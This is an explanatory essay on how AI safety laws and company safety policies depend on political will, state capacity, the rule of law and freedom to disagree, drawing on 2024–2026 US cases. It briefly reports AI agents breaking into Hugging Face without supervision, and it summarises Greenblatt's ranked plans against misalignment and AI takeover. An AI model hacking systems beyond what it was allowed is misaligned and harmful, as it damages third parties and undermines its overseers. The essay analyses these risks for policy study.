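# How government and company AI safety measures depend on a favourable political environment

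## Two channels for AI safety and the politics they rely on

AI safety policy is the set of rules, institutions and commitments meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, and his *Policy on the AI Exponential* names four dangers that such policy should cover: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Part of this list became real in 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, without human supervision. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* lists the break-in among the reasons public fear of AI grew that autumn.

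Efforts to reduce these risks run through two channels. The *government channel* consists of safety measures that governments take, such as laws, executive orders, testing institutes, export controls and treaties. The Utah bill HB 286 is a typical example. It applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold only very large models cross. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have required the largest of these developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

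The *company channel* consists of safety measures that an AI company adopts for itself, such as a frontier safety framework (a published policy on the tests and protections its most capable models need) or limits on how customers may use a model. For example, NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead* reports OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company now writes a safety case before a training run that it expects to raise a model's capability significantly. A safety case is an evidence-backed argument that going ahead is acceptably safe.

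Government rules are needed mainly because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to rivals that do not. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) point out that AI companies have commercial reasons to resist costly provisions like transparency rules and outside verification, especially when competition rewards secrecy and speed. A law binds reluctant firms as well as willing ones. OpenAI also supported binding rules in September 2026, when its chief global affairs officer wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

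The case for the company channel is that companies can act faster than governments and know more about the models. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI may change beyond recognition in that time. Companies also hold the models, and Wilkinson and colleagues write that governments mostly lack the computing resources, expertise and legal authority to examine a proprietary model independently. Altman has urged companies to begin without waiting for legislation, but has also welcomed a federal law.

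### From proposal to effect

A government measure has to get through adoption, funding, staffing, enforcement and survival, and at each stage different people can stop it.

To become US federal law, a bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives and, in practice, 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, because a minority can use the filibuster to block a vote on most bills. The president must then sign it. If he vetoes it, Congress can override him only with the votes of 67 senators and 290 representatives (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). In the November 2026 elections the Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A united Democratic party would therefore need four Republican senators to pass an AI safety bill, and eleven Republican senators and up to 31 Republican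 representatives to override a veto by President Trump. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk for the organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks passing a bill is probably achievable but overriding a veto would be pretty hard at the present level of concern. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says members of both parties back compulsory rules for the most advanced models, but divided government leaves their scope and timing uncertain.

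Congress can get around a veto by attaching a provision to a bill that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin suggests funding the government's AI testing centre this way. Treaties are harder because they also need rival states to agree. Chatham House's researchers consider enforceable agreements politically untenable for both leading AI powers at present, because the United States prefers to shield its industry from regulation and China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

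Funding depends on legislators continuing to pay for what they or their predecessors passed. The European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, and Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute in 2023. For comparison, the digital industry reportedly spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025. Hiring staff with public money also requires an agency head with a mandate and engineers willing to work for the state. Regulators cannot hire enough engineers to match the industry, so they rely on what developers report about themselves or on access that developers grant voluntarily. The regulated companies' consent therefore still matters after a law has passed.

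Enforcement depends on officials who choose to act against a particular firm and, if the firm sues, on judges who let them. The measure must then survive the next legislature and the next president, and a state law must also survive federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off part of a federal broadband grant from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado, under this pressure, replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on consumer notices. It did so before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says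 the replacement drops many of the original's safety and testing requirements.

A company policy is easier to introduce, because publishing one costs little and needs only the consent of the company's leadership. Following it is harder when a test result or a weak safety case is a reason to hold back a model. The staff who run the tests must feel free to report bad news, and the head of research must accept it. The chief executive must give up revenue while competitors go on selling, and the board and investors must let him. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which would give many more people a financial stake in each delay. Altman has said that a slower pace, where safety work needs it, will be "well worth this cost". How OpenAI behaves when a delay would lose it revenue is much better evidence than this statement of intent.

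No law gives outsiders a vote in that decision, but the state can change the incentives behind it as a customer, a regulator and the enforcer of competition law. If several companies agreed to slow down together, they might need an exemption from antitrust rules against collusion. Altman mentioned such an exemption when he urged companies not to wait for one. Without coordination, each policy covers only one company. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes company scaling policies as strong at "local gating" (control over an organisation's own releases) but weak at adapting to outside shocks.

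### What makes an environment favourable

A *favourable political environment* is one in which those in power want or tolerate a measure, the state can carry it out, and courts and elections still constrain the government. These conditions can fail separately. Company policies often need only tolerance, while laws need active support from someone with a vote.

*Political will* is decision-makers' willingness to make sacrifices for AI safety. Public opinion influences political will but is distinct from it. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development, but the president opposes binding regulation and can veto it.

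*State capacity* means the money, staff, computing power and legal authority to carry out what politicians have decided. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) treats readiness for AI as a combination of abilities, including research, infrastructure and governance, that no single legal instrument can supply. Capacity can shrink even when the law does not change. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a briefing for clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how far staffing and budget cuts have weakened CISA, the US agency that helps defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

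Under the *rule of law*, officials apply the rules as written and equally to everyone, and courts can stop them when they do not. The last condition is *freedom to disagree*, which means that a company can refuse a government request, an employee can report a danger, and an advocacy group can take a ministry to court, all without reprisal. The company channel depends heavily on this condition, because a company's policy does little if the company must abandon it whenever the government objects.

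*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) divides the subject differently. It lists resources, institutional capacity, regulatory infrastructure, political stability and public trust as things that may be in short supply, and adds the influence of powerful companies as another obstacle. The fourfold version has the advantage of showing that a government with plenty of will and capacity but weak courts could adopt a safety measure very fast, and nobody could then stop it from using the measure for something else.

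### Four unfavourable cases

An *indifferent* government is focused on other issues. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023. By early 2025 the series had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where US vice president JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, suggests changes of government, competing priorities and a sharper sense of international competition as possible explanations. A government can be indifferent to safety and still be keenly interested in AI. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, argues that world leaders have partly grasped how important the technology will be but have drawn quite different conclusions from those safety advocates hoped for.

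A *hostile* government acts to repeal, weaken, redirect or punish a measure. Utah's HB 286 cleared a state House committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, withdrew it. Fiefia is a Republican, so the hostility came from his own party.

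People who care about preventing accidents can still have reasons to oppose such bills. The White House wants a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, argues that state rules can contradict one another and that the cost of complying with all of them hurts small firms most. But he agreed with Fiefia that AI needs more oversight. NDTV reports that critics close to the White House suspect the largest AI companies of seeking rules that would protect their dominance.

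That suspicion belongs to a further case, the *captured* government, in which an interested party steers public decisions to its own benefit. The sale of advanced AI chips to China may be an example. After months of lobbying by the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times report about Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore that Commerce Department agents were investigating for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents months into the investigation, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and in November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. House Democrats are investigating. Capture is still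 an allegation here, and lobbying alone does not prove it.

The charge is also made in both directions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's call for binding rules would revive claims that Anthropic wants to lock in its lead. According to Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026), OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC, a campaign fund that can raise and spend without limit, which seeks *preemption*, the displacement of state AI laws by federal law. Evidence that a decision went against its merits because of who asked for it would settle such disputes.

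Finally, a government may be too *unstable* to keep a policy, even one it wants to keep. The United States offers only a mild example, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Now called CAISSI, it has had three names since its founding as the AI Safety Institute and has recently changed leaders and staff. Such instability does damage even without ill will, because a company has little reason to build a testing programme around a rule it expects to disappear.

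### Policy change and democratic backsliding

These cases need not involve any threat to democracy. A new government that drops its predecessor's AI rules may be making a mistake, but if it won a fair election and uses its lawful powers, it has made an ordinary change of policy. *Democratic backsliding* is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, the press and other checks by a government that came to power legally. The difference lies in how the government acted and whether its opponents can still undo the result. The content of the policy doesn't show which is happening, since a government could bring in strict AI safety rules while dismantling the courts.

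The 2026 American midterm elections were an ordinary political change that helped supporters of regulation. Voters gave both houses of Congress to the opposition. How much AI influenced their votes is uncertain. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but notes that more people named other issues. Fiefia's career is a smaller example of ordinary political change. He lost his bill but remained able to try again. Four months after the White House letter, he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and he plans to bring his proposal back.

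Some acts are harder to classify as within or outside the rules. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, contends that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. An administration that makes an aggressive legal claim is still playing by the rules as long as it obeys the courts when it loses. Selective punishment is more worrying. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* accuses the executive of "notorious overreach" and cites its recent treatment of Anthropic as a reason to put judges between officials and AI companies. Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes heavy AI regulation, so a wish for stricter safety rules does not explain its complaint.

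After an ordinary political change, supporters of a safety measure can argue, sue, campaign and perhaps win it back. Democratic backsliding takes away those remedies too, and the government may then interpret any safety law still on the books however it wants.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement on this subject is about how often things go that badly and how much can be done beforehand. One question is whether a measure written into statute or placed in a protected agency outlasts the people who made it or only takes longer to undo. Another is whether a company that depends on investors, customers and official goodwill would keep an expensive policy once those in power want it gone.

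A government power to block AI models could also be misused. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the release of a dangerous model, but only over the four risks he identifies, and with protections against political favouritism. Cato argues that no official should be able to shut down a model without first persuading a judge, on explicit criteria and with the burden of proof on the government. Both want tight limits, but they differ on how far any limits could be trusted to restrain an executive that dislikes a particular company.

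The remaining dispute is about whether political support will return soon enough. Chatham House's researchers believe that a major AI crisis could quickly shift the constraints that have stalled international agreement. Wiblin guesses that it will take another shock, at least as startling as the Hugging Face attack, to change Trump's mind or produce a majority that can override him. He also thinks companies may be able to fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. If he is right on both counts, strong political support could return too late to do much good.

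## The view that both channels fail together in a hostile environment

The most pessimistic view is that a hostile government can damage both channels at once, leaving people without a backup when they most need one. If only one channel fails, the other can still provide some protection. A company can still test its models if Congress rejects a testing requirement, and a law can still bind a company that drops its safety policy. Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* for cases where several safeguards fail together because they rest on the same condition. For example, a single flood can stop two backup generators in the same basement.

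This view assumes that protection against AI risk depends heavily on political will, and that hostility in government spreads to companies and to the people who press them for stricter policies. The case for the first assumption is better developed than the case for the second.

### Greenblatt's ladder of plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks five strategies by how much political will they need. All five concern misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and eventually take control from humans.

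Plan A needs strong international cooperation. It would allow about ten years in which governments and companies invest heavily in safety while AI capabilities grow slowly and under control. Plan B needs the US government to secure one to three years of lead time for concentrated safety work. Plan C needs the leading AI company to use its lead over rivals, perhaps two to nine months, to work on misalignment. It would then hand further work over to AI systems quickly and perhaps crudely. Plan D needs very little institutional support. A small team inside a company would use a limited share of the company's computing power to have AI models do safety research and to prepare a plausibly safe handover. Under Plan E, there is almost no dedicated effort, and the main task left is to raise political will.

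Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and another could reasonably choose very different numbers. The ordering is easier to defend, because people with more time have more chances to find and correct a fault, and Plan A allows at least thirteen times as long as Plan C.

A hostile American government rules out Plan B. It probably rules out Plan A too, since an agreement on advanced AI would achieve little without the United States. A willing company could still attempt Plan C, but only if it is free to use its lead as it likes. A government that sees AI as a race with China might press the company to release its model sooner, or help its rivals catch up. Plan D requires less, but a team of safety researchers still needs managers who tolerate it, and they may stop if they think the team will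 get the company into trouble with officials.

Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, and stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. That advice makes sense only if companies can do useful work when governments will not help. His ranking is good support for the claim that losing political will is harmful, but it doesn't show that hostility in Washington would push a company from Plan C down to Plan E.

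Benton, in *Benton's Quick takes*, asks what hope would remain for international cooperation on AI safety or pandemics if America became authoritarian. Benton suggests that protecting liberal democracy there may be the most important issue, but doubts that the problem is very tractable. Authoritarian states can, however, keep agreements that suit them. The Soviet Union signed arms control treaties with the United States during the Cold War. An authoritarian America might do the same if its leaders feared losing control of AI, although foreign governments would have fewer independent courts, journalists and legislators to help them detect cheating.

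### The argument from democratic backsliding

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many people in AI safety have ties to it. Early in Trump's second term, an anonymous contributor to its online forum argued that democratic backsliding would make nearly all of the movement's causes harder to advance.

The writer assumes that the Republican Party under Trump is no longer substantially committed to democracy and the rule of law, and will keep testing constitutional limits. The writer considers democratic backsliding very likely and thinks it may lead to a hybrid regime, where parties still contest elections, but on unequal terms, and some people have fewer civil liberties than others. Business magnates can become exceptionally influential in such a regime. Those who own AI companies would dislike attempts to slow them down, and might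 get the state to weaken AI safety advocacy. The writer also expects talented people to leave the civil service, and thinks anyone who argued for dialogue with China might be accused of sympathising with it. Such accusations would be particularly bad for a treaty on AI.

The writer objects on moral grounds to keeping quiet until the danger passes, and also thinks it would fail. If democracy is lost, even people who never criticised the government will lose the room to advocate. Silence may protect an individual or a charity for a while, but it can't preserve the conditions in which a safety campaign might later succeed.

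Many Republicans would reject the premises, and the writer claims only to be fairly confident of them. The writer also allowed that overwhelming Democratic victories in 2024, 2026 and beyond could change the outlook, but the Democrats lost in 2024. AI executives don't act as a bloc, which weakens the claim about magnates. Some magnates may well use the state against safety advocates, but by the autumn of 2026 Amodei and OpenAI's chief global affairs officer were both calling for binding federal rules. OpenAI's president, meanwhile, was helping to fund a campaign against state rules.

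Forum members had similar disputes under other posts, including *Averting autocracy in the United States of America*, from late 2024. One sceptic there called fears for American democracy hyperbolic, arguing that American institutions had held up in Trump's first term. The sceptic offered to bet, at odds of 90 to 10, that the next election would be about as free and fair as the last three. Others answered that even a one in twenty chance of a rigged election would justify alarm. They also thought the first term was a poor guide, because loyalists were about to replace the officials who had refused unlawful requests. One critic agreed that the next election would probably be fair but expected Trump to make later ones, which the bet did not cover, easier to rig.

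A commenter on *Is American democracy at risk?* saw no serious risk that Trump would harass former officials, seek a third term or openly defy a court order. The commenter also defended Trump's right to dismiss executive branch employees, calling it a matter of accountability to voters. The author replied that the post's argument depended less on actual harassment than on fear of it, because people who expect punishment may avoid checking the president's power even if he would never have punished them.

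This reply means the pessimistic view doesn't require the end of democracy. *Democratic Resilience in the United States* describes severe backsliding but also identifies important impediments to a "competitive authoritarian regime", in which democratic institutions are a façade and neither voters nor checks and balances can hold power to account. Even if those impediments hold, a company's chief executive could still decide that a public quarrel with the government would do the company too much harm.

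Somer and McCoy (2026) find in *Alarm or Caution?* that in countries where democracy is eroding, its defenders often differ in how they perceive the danger, how urgent they think it is, and which methods and priorities they choose. These differences make common-cause failure more likely, because people who disagree about whether there is an emergency are slow to defend one another.

### How a channel can fail

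*Repeal* is the simplest mechanism. Whoever has the authority to make a rule withdraws it, and officials lose their legal basis for acting. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, but repealing a statute takes a vote in Congress. Repeal can also weaken the company channel, because some companies write safety policies partly to prepare for or shape regulation, and they have less reason to keep an expensive policy once they stop expecting a law.

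A government can get a similar result to repeal, less publicly, by cutting staff and budget while the rule formally stays in place. Testing an advanced model takes engineers, computing power and people whom the developers trust with confidential information. If those people leave, a later government can restore the money in one budget but may need years to rebuild the team. *Is American democracy at risk?* cites reports that the second Trump administration dismissed over 300 employees of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, then tried to reinstate them and had trouble doing so. That case suggests a government can lose staff it needs without being hostile to their work.

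*Redirection* leaves the institution and its staff in place but changes what they do. New leaders might tell a testing centre to promote exports or look for political bias in chatbots instead of studying the risk of biological weapons. The centre would still publish reports, so outsiders might take a while to notice. Changing the people in charge can have the same effect. The forum post also reports that Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit government departments, and its author worries about what happens if loyalists replace them. Defenders of the dismissals answer that an elected president should be able to choose his own officials. Even if they are right, a safety body under close presidential control will only be as independent as the president wants.

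Federal preemption matters because each state can otherwise pass its own law, as several did on AI safety while federal policy retreated. If Congress displaces state law, a single vote can undo all of these safeguards, which could previously succeed or fail separately. The threat of preemption alone can be enough to make a state change its law, as when Colorado rewrote its AI Act before any court had ruled. Preemption does not harm safety if the federal rule is as strict as the state rules it replaces, and most of the dispute is about whether it would be.

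Those four mechanisms act on governments. Through *coercion of companies*, a hostile government can also weaken company safety measures. The state buys AI services, approves mergers, grants export licences and investigates breaches of the law, so officials have many ways to penalise a company for a safety policy. They might cancel a contract, open an inquiry or designate the company a supply chain risk, a finding that it endangers national security, which can bar its products from defence work. The US government's dispute with Anthropic is the main test so far. Even without a threat, a company may remove a restriction that it expects officials to dislike.

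A company's exposure depends partly on its own choices. In the forum debate, one commenter argued that if human-level AI arrives under the present administration, much will depend on how closely the companies have tied themselves to the national security state. Another doubted that anyone could persuade Anthropic's leaders to loosen those ties, because doing so would go against the company's interests. A company that earns much of its revenue from defence contracts has more to lose from refusing government demands than one that sells mainly to consumers. But a supplier that the military can't easily replace may have more room to bargain.

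*Retaliation against advocates* can damage both channels, because the same charities, researchers and employees often draft bills, criticise company policies and report breaches. A government can investigate a charity's finances, question its tax status, sue it or deny visas to its staff. Pursuing each target takes officials some effort, but the example also deters people they never approach. Six months before Trump's re-election, Brechenmacher (2024) wrote in *Defending Civic Space in the United States* that American civil society organisations already faced a widening range of legal, political and security threats.

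Silence is hard to measure because people who are afraid to speak rarely explain why. The evidence from effective altruism is suggestive but limited. The anonymous contributor withheld their name because they worried about the consequences of criticising Trump. A commenter on *Averting autocracy in the United States of America* predicted that people who hoped to work with the new administration would not discuss the subject honestly. Another found that the forum was the second result in a web search for their name, so a future employer could easily read their comments.

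A commenter under *Why isn't anti-fascism a bigger topic at EAG events*, a 2026 post, alleges that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences, allowed no talks or events on democracy at its San Francisco conference that year. The centre reportedly cited its charitable tax status, although American charities may discuss policy as long as they stay out of election campaigns. The commenter suspects that the centre was afraid of angering the administration. According to a further reply, someone at the centre who had no direct part in the policy thought it was made in a scramble rather than as a deliberate strategy. All of this is second-hand. The commenter and some colleagues also held a well-attended event on democracy alongside the conference, so people could still discuss the subject outside the official programme.

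### A worked example of common-cause failure

A hypothetical example helps show how much a shared dependence matters. Suppose each channel has a 60% chance of success in a favourable environment and a 10% chance in a hostile one, and the two environments are equally likely. Suppose also that within each environment, the channels succeed or fail independently.

In the favourable environment, the chance that at least one channel succeeds is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and in the hostile one it is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The overall chance is halfway between them, at 0.515. Someone who knew only that each channel succeeds with probability 0.35 on average across the two environments, and assumed that the channels were fully independent, would overestimate the overall chance as 1 − 0.65², or 0.578.

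A third channel could be either another of the same kind, such as a second law that needs the same government's support, or a weaker measure that succeeds with probability 0.2 whatever the politics.

| Channels | Favourable environment | Hostile environment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary channel | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.350 |
| Two ordinary channels | 0.840 | 0.190 | 0.515 |
| Three ordinary channels | 0.936 | 0.271 | 0.604 |
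| Two ordinary channels and one that ignores politics | 0.872 | 0.352 | 0.612 |

The measure that does not depend on politics adds slightly more than an ordinary third channel, although its average chance of success is much lower (0.2 against 0.35). An ordinary third channel mostly succeeds when one of the other two would have succeeded anyway. The measure that does not depend on politics helps mostly in the hostile environment, where the other two usually fail. With these figures, it is the better addition if its chance of success is above about 0.18.

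This advantage disappears if the probability of a hostile environment is below about 0.44, when another ordinary channel is the better choice. The example shows that a list of safeguards can look more reassuring than it should, and that the estimated probability of hostility can change which safeguard to add next. It doesn't prove that safety advocates should give up on laws and company policies in favour of work that needs no political support.

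The calculation also assumes that one working channel is enough, which may be wrong for some risks. A company's tests might be useless without a law that makes the company act on the results, and the law might be useless unless the company has developed good tests. If safety needs both channels, their shared dependence on politics makes success more likely, because the channels tend to succeed together as well as fail together. In the example, both succeed with probability 0.185, compared with 0.123 if they were independent.

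### When one channel makes up for the other

The pessimistic view is wrong if one channel becomes more likely to succeed when the other becomes less likely to. Suppose that companies relax when the state is looking after safety and make more effort when it isn't. In the most extreme version, the company channel succeeds with probability 0.1 in the favourable environment and 0.6 in the hostile one, and these probabilities are reversed for the government channel. Each channel's average probability of success is still 0.35, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.64 in either environment, which is higher than if the channels were independent.

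When one channel weakens, another may partly replace it. State legislators may act because Congress hasn't, and employees and customers may ask more of a company when no regulator is watching it. Public concern can also grow when a government dismisses a danger that people have seen in the news. But the replacement can attract hostility too. Utah's bill on AI safety plans was partly a response to the lack of a federal law, and the White House helped to defeat it. How well one channel can replace another therefore depends on whether opponents object to the particular measure or to any constraint on AI, whoever imposes it.

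### When hostility covers only some measures

Governments are rarely hostile to everything that reduces AI risk. The Trump administration opposed Utah's bill but said it wanted a light national standard. Republican opposition to earlier AI rules may have come largely from a dislike of regulation and a wish to reject the Biden administration's record. Neither motive is an objection to preventing catastrophes. A politician with these motives might block a licensing law but fund defences against cyberattacks and let companies test their models as they choose.

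In the worked example, if a hostile government leaves the company channel alone half the time, the chance that at least one of the two channels succeeds rises from 0.515 to 0.628. This is a bigger improvement than either of the third channels achieved. On these figures, keeping a dispute over legislation from spreading to company policies would help more than adding another safeguard.

If officials associate AI safety with the opposing party, they may reject proposals because of who supports them, so several quite different proposals can fail together. Commenters on the forum recalled that Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, two of effective altruism's most prominent donors, had been major donors to the Democratic Party, though Bankman-Fried also gave to Republicans. One argued that a more openly political movement would have had less influence after Trump's victory. This is a serious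 objection to the anonymous contributor's advice against keeping quiet, because speaking out about democracy might lead officials who dislike some safety measures to dislike all of them. The contributor would presumably answer that such influence lasts only as long as officials find the advocates useful.

### Competition as a rival explanation

Even if both channels weaken in the same year, politics may not be the reason. Commercial competition gives AI companies a motive to lobby against laws and to loosen their own policies, under friendly and hostile governments alike. Telling the two explanations apart would require looking at what companies do when the political environment changes but competition doesn't, and at whether the companies most exposed to government pressure weaken their policies the most. If competition is the main cause, a more favourable government could reopen the government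 channel, but company policies would stay weak until a law changed what companies gain by neglecting safety.

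## The view that safety policy can adapt to any elected government

A more hopeful view is that safety measures depend on politics but that this dependence is manageable. Few elected governments want a cyberattack on the power grid or a new biological weapon, whatever they think of regulation. Safety advocates can therefore look for measures that the current government has its own reasons to adopt, and keep the others ready for its successors. If that works, a change of government affects which measures are possible but rarely rules out all of them.

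### What advocates could offer a Republican government

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, made an early case for this view in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, written soon after Trump's re-election in November 2024. He argued that Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously, because Democrats tended to attach all their other causes to every policy. His main example was the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the federal standards agency that advised companies to consult environmental groups, among many others, about trade-offs involving equity and the planet. Several state bills then cited the framework, some as a minimum standard. Ball thought guidance this broad was unlikely to reduce major risks and had turned many Republicans against AI safety, to the point that some wanted to close the AI Safety Institute.

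Ball would keep scientific work on major risks, including alignment and interpretability (the study of how models work inside). The government could hire good engineers for this work and form partnerships with leading AI companies. He would drop the wider social agenda, and he would put off strict regulation because catastrophic risk was still mostly theoretical. He called this an opportunity, not a prediction, and said it would probably take compromise.

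Other advocates sorted their proposals by how well they fitted Republican interests in national security and economic growth. They favoured action against chip smuggling to China, better cybersecurity at AI companies, and limits on AI that could help someone build biological or nuclear weapons. They expected no progress on safety-only treaties, which would mostly restrict American companies, or on rules that slowed the industry. Some saw the Defense Department as a future ally, because Republicans are less likely to cut its budget than a civilian agency's.

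Jon Askonas, a political scientist with good contacts among Washington conservatives, was less optimistic. In December 2024 he predicted in an interview with Ball and the journalist Lee that existential risk would not be a priority. He was right at first, but the administration turned back towards testing in 2026. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* credits this change to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at developing cyberattacks alarmed officials. So Republicans could take a major AI risk seriously, as Ball had said, but a new capability seems to have persuaded them more than a narrower agenda did. Ball called the resulting executive order a mistake. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, he thought it prepared the way for licensing AI models.

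His reaction illustrates how advocates could give up the broad agenda and find that sceptics still reject the narrow one. LawAI, a legal research institute, complains in a commentary that Ball and other thoughtful sceptics of regulation accept targeted rules on catastrophic risk in principle, then oppose the bills that contain them. The complaint is only partly fair to Ball. He opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest models, but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later. In May 2026 he and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, jointly called for tighter chip export controls and mandatory safety audits (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Their proposal is good evidence that common ground exists, although two former advisers can agree more easily than two parties can.

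That common ground may not cover every risk. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball said he thought it fairly unlikely that a superintelligent AI would turn against humanity. An agenda that he and others like him could accept might deal well with cyberattacks and biological weapons but do little about loss of control.

### Whittlestone's three paths

Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, sets out three ways to make progress when governments have lost interest. The first is to raise their interest by persuading decision-makers directly or persuading the public to pressure them. This assumes that people would care more if they were better informed, which she considers reasonable up to a point.

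Some campaigners take this path without softening their message. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that his group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 backed its campaign on superintelligence, extinction risk and binding regulation. This is the group's own count, and supporting a campaign commits a lawmaker to much less than voting for a law does. Still, it suggests that advocates can get lawmakers to listen without hiding their concerns.

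Whittlestone's second path takes political interest as fixed and looks for policies that also serve other goals. One example is using AI to develop vaccines, which would help against pathogens designed with AI and appeal to a government that wants innovation. Another is improving the state's ability to monitor AI, as Britain's testing institute does. Officials could use the same expertise to spot promising applications and understand foreign threats. She also suggests preparing for crises such as a wave of AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure, which would be expensive for any government and could come soon. She insists that each policy must "genuinely" serve the other goal.

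The same approach can work outside the United States. *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers* summarises Anton Leicht's January 2026 argument that advocates in middle powers should shift their focus from global governance to national interests. They might, for instance, help their governments manage the arrival of AI in the economy.

The third path is to prepare for the next rise in interest by drafting regulation that has no chance of passing today. That rise may be close. In the August 2026 ChinaTalk interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht expected both parties to enter 2027 feeling that they had to act on AI before the next election.

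### Why a new name is not enough

After Trump's victory, many advocates began to speak of "AI security" instead of "AI safety". Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie think tank, argued in February 2025 that the new name would fail unless the agenda changed too. In 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI, so experts could warn them of its dangers while explaining it. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, founded a testing institute and hosted a summit after meeting such experts. By 2025 many politicians believed they already understood AI, and their staff could easily find out which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Leicht expected officials who heard the old proposals from a newly named "head of AI security" to ask what the difference was.

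Adding secure data centres and strict export controls to advocates' 2023 recommendations had not helped either. Leicht wanted advocates to say which of those recommendations they would give up. For example, people who worry that military competition will make AI more dangerous can't easily present themselves as a national security movement.

A reader who replied to Leicht thought that saying "security" instead of "safety" could change the meaning. The reader argued that safety is about harm we might do to others, while security is about harm that might be done to us, and that only security will get states to cooperate. In this view AI itself is a potential adversary, so loss of control belongs on the security agenda. Officials who think only of China or terrorists would still need to be convinced that AI is a potential adversary too.

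The deeper problem, in Leicht's view, was that safety advocates had no leverage. He described three levers they lacked:

- *Public priority.* Most people support safety rules when a pollster asks, but in early 2025 they did not rank AI safety among the issues they cared about most. A politician could ignore it at little cost.
- *A party platform.* A cause that belongs to one party gets its turn when that party wins. AI safety seemed Democratic enough to provoke Republican retaliation, but Democrats did not campaign on it or do much to defend it.
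- *Cheap bipartisan measures.* Congress passes some bills quietly because neither party gains from a fight over them. That requires a low price in money and politics, and safety advocates often asked for things that looked expensive in both.

The midterm poll on AI and data centres suggests that the first lever has since become stronger, although people who object to a nearby data centre may not care about dangerous models. Getting people to act is harder than getting them to agree. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries on political messages about AI's economic effects. The messages changed people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less willing to take part in political campaigns. Messages about catastrophes might have different effects.

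Leicht also warned against "poisoned" wins, which improve safety a little but badly damage the safety movement's credibility. His examples were broad state AI bills and alliances with unions or environmentalists. If a state law drove a few start-ups away, opponents would blame the movement, and the law would probably do little to control advanced AI.

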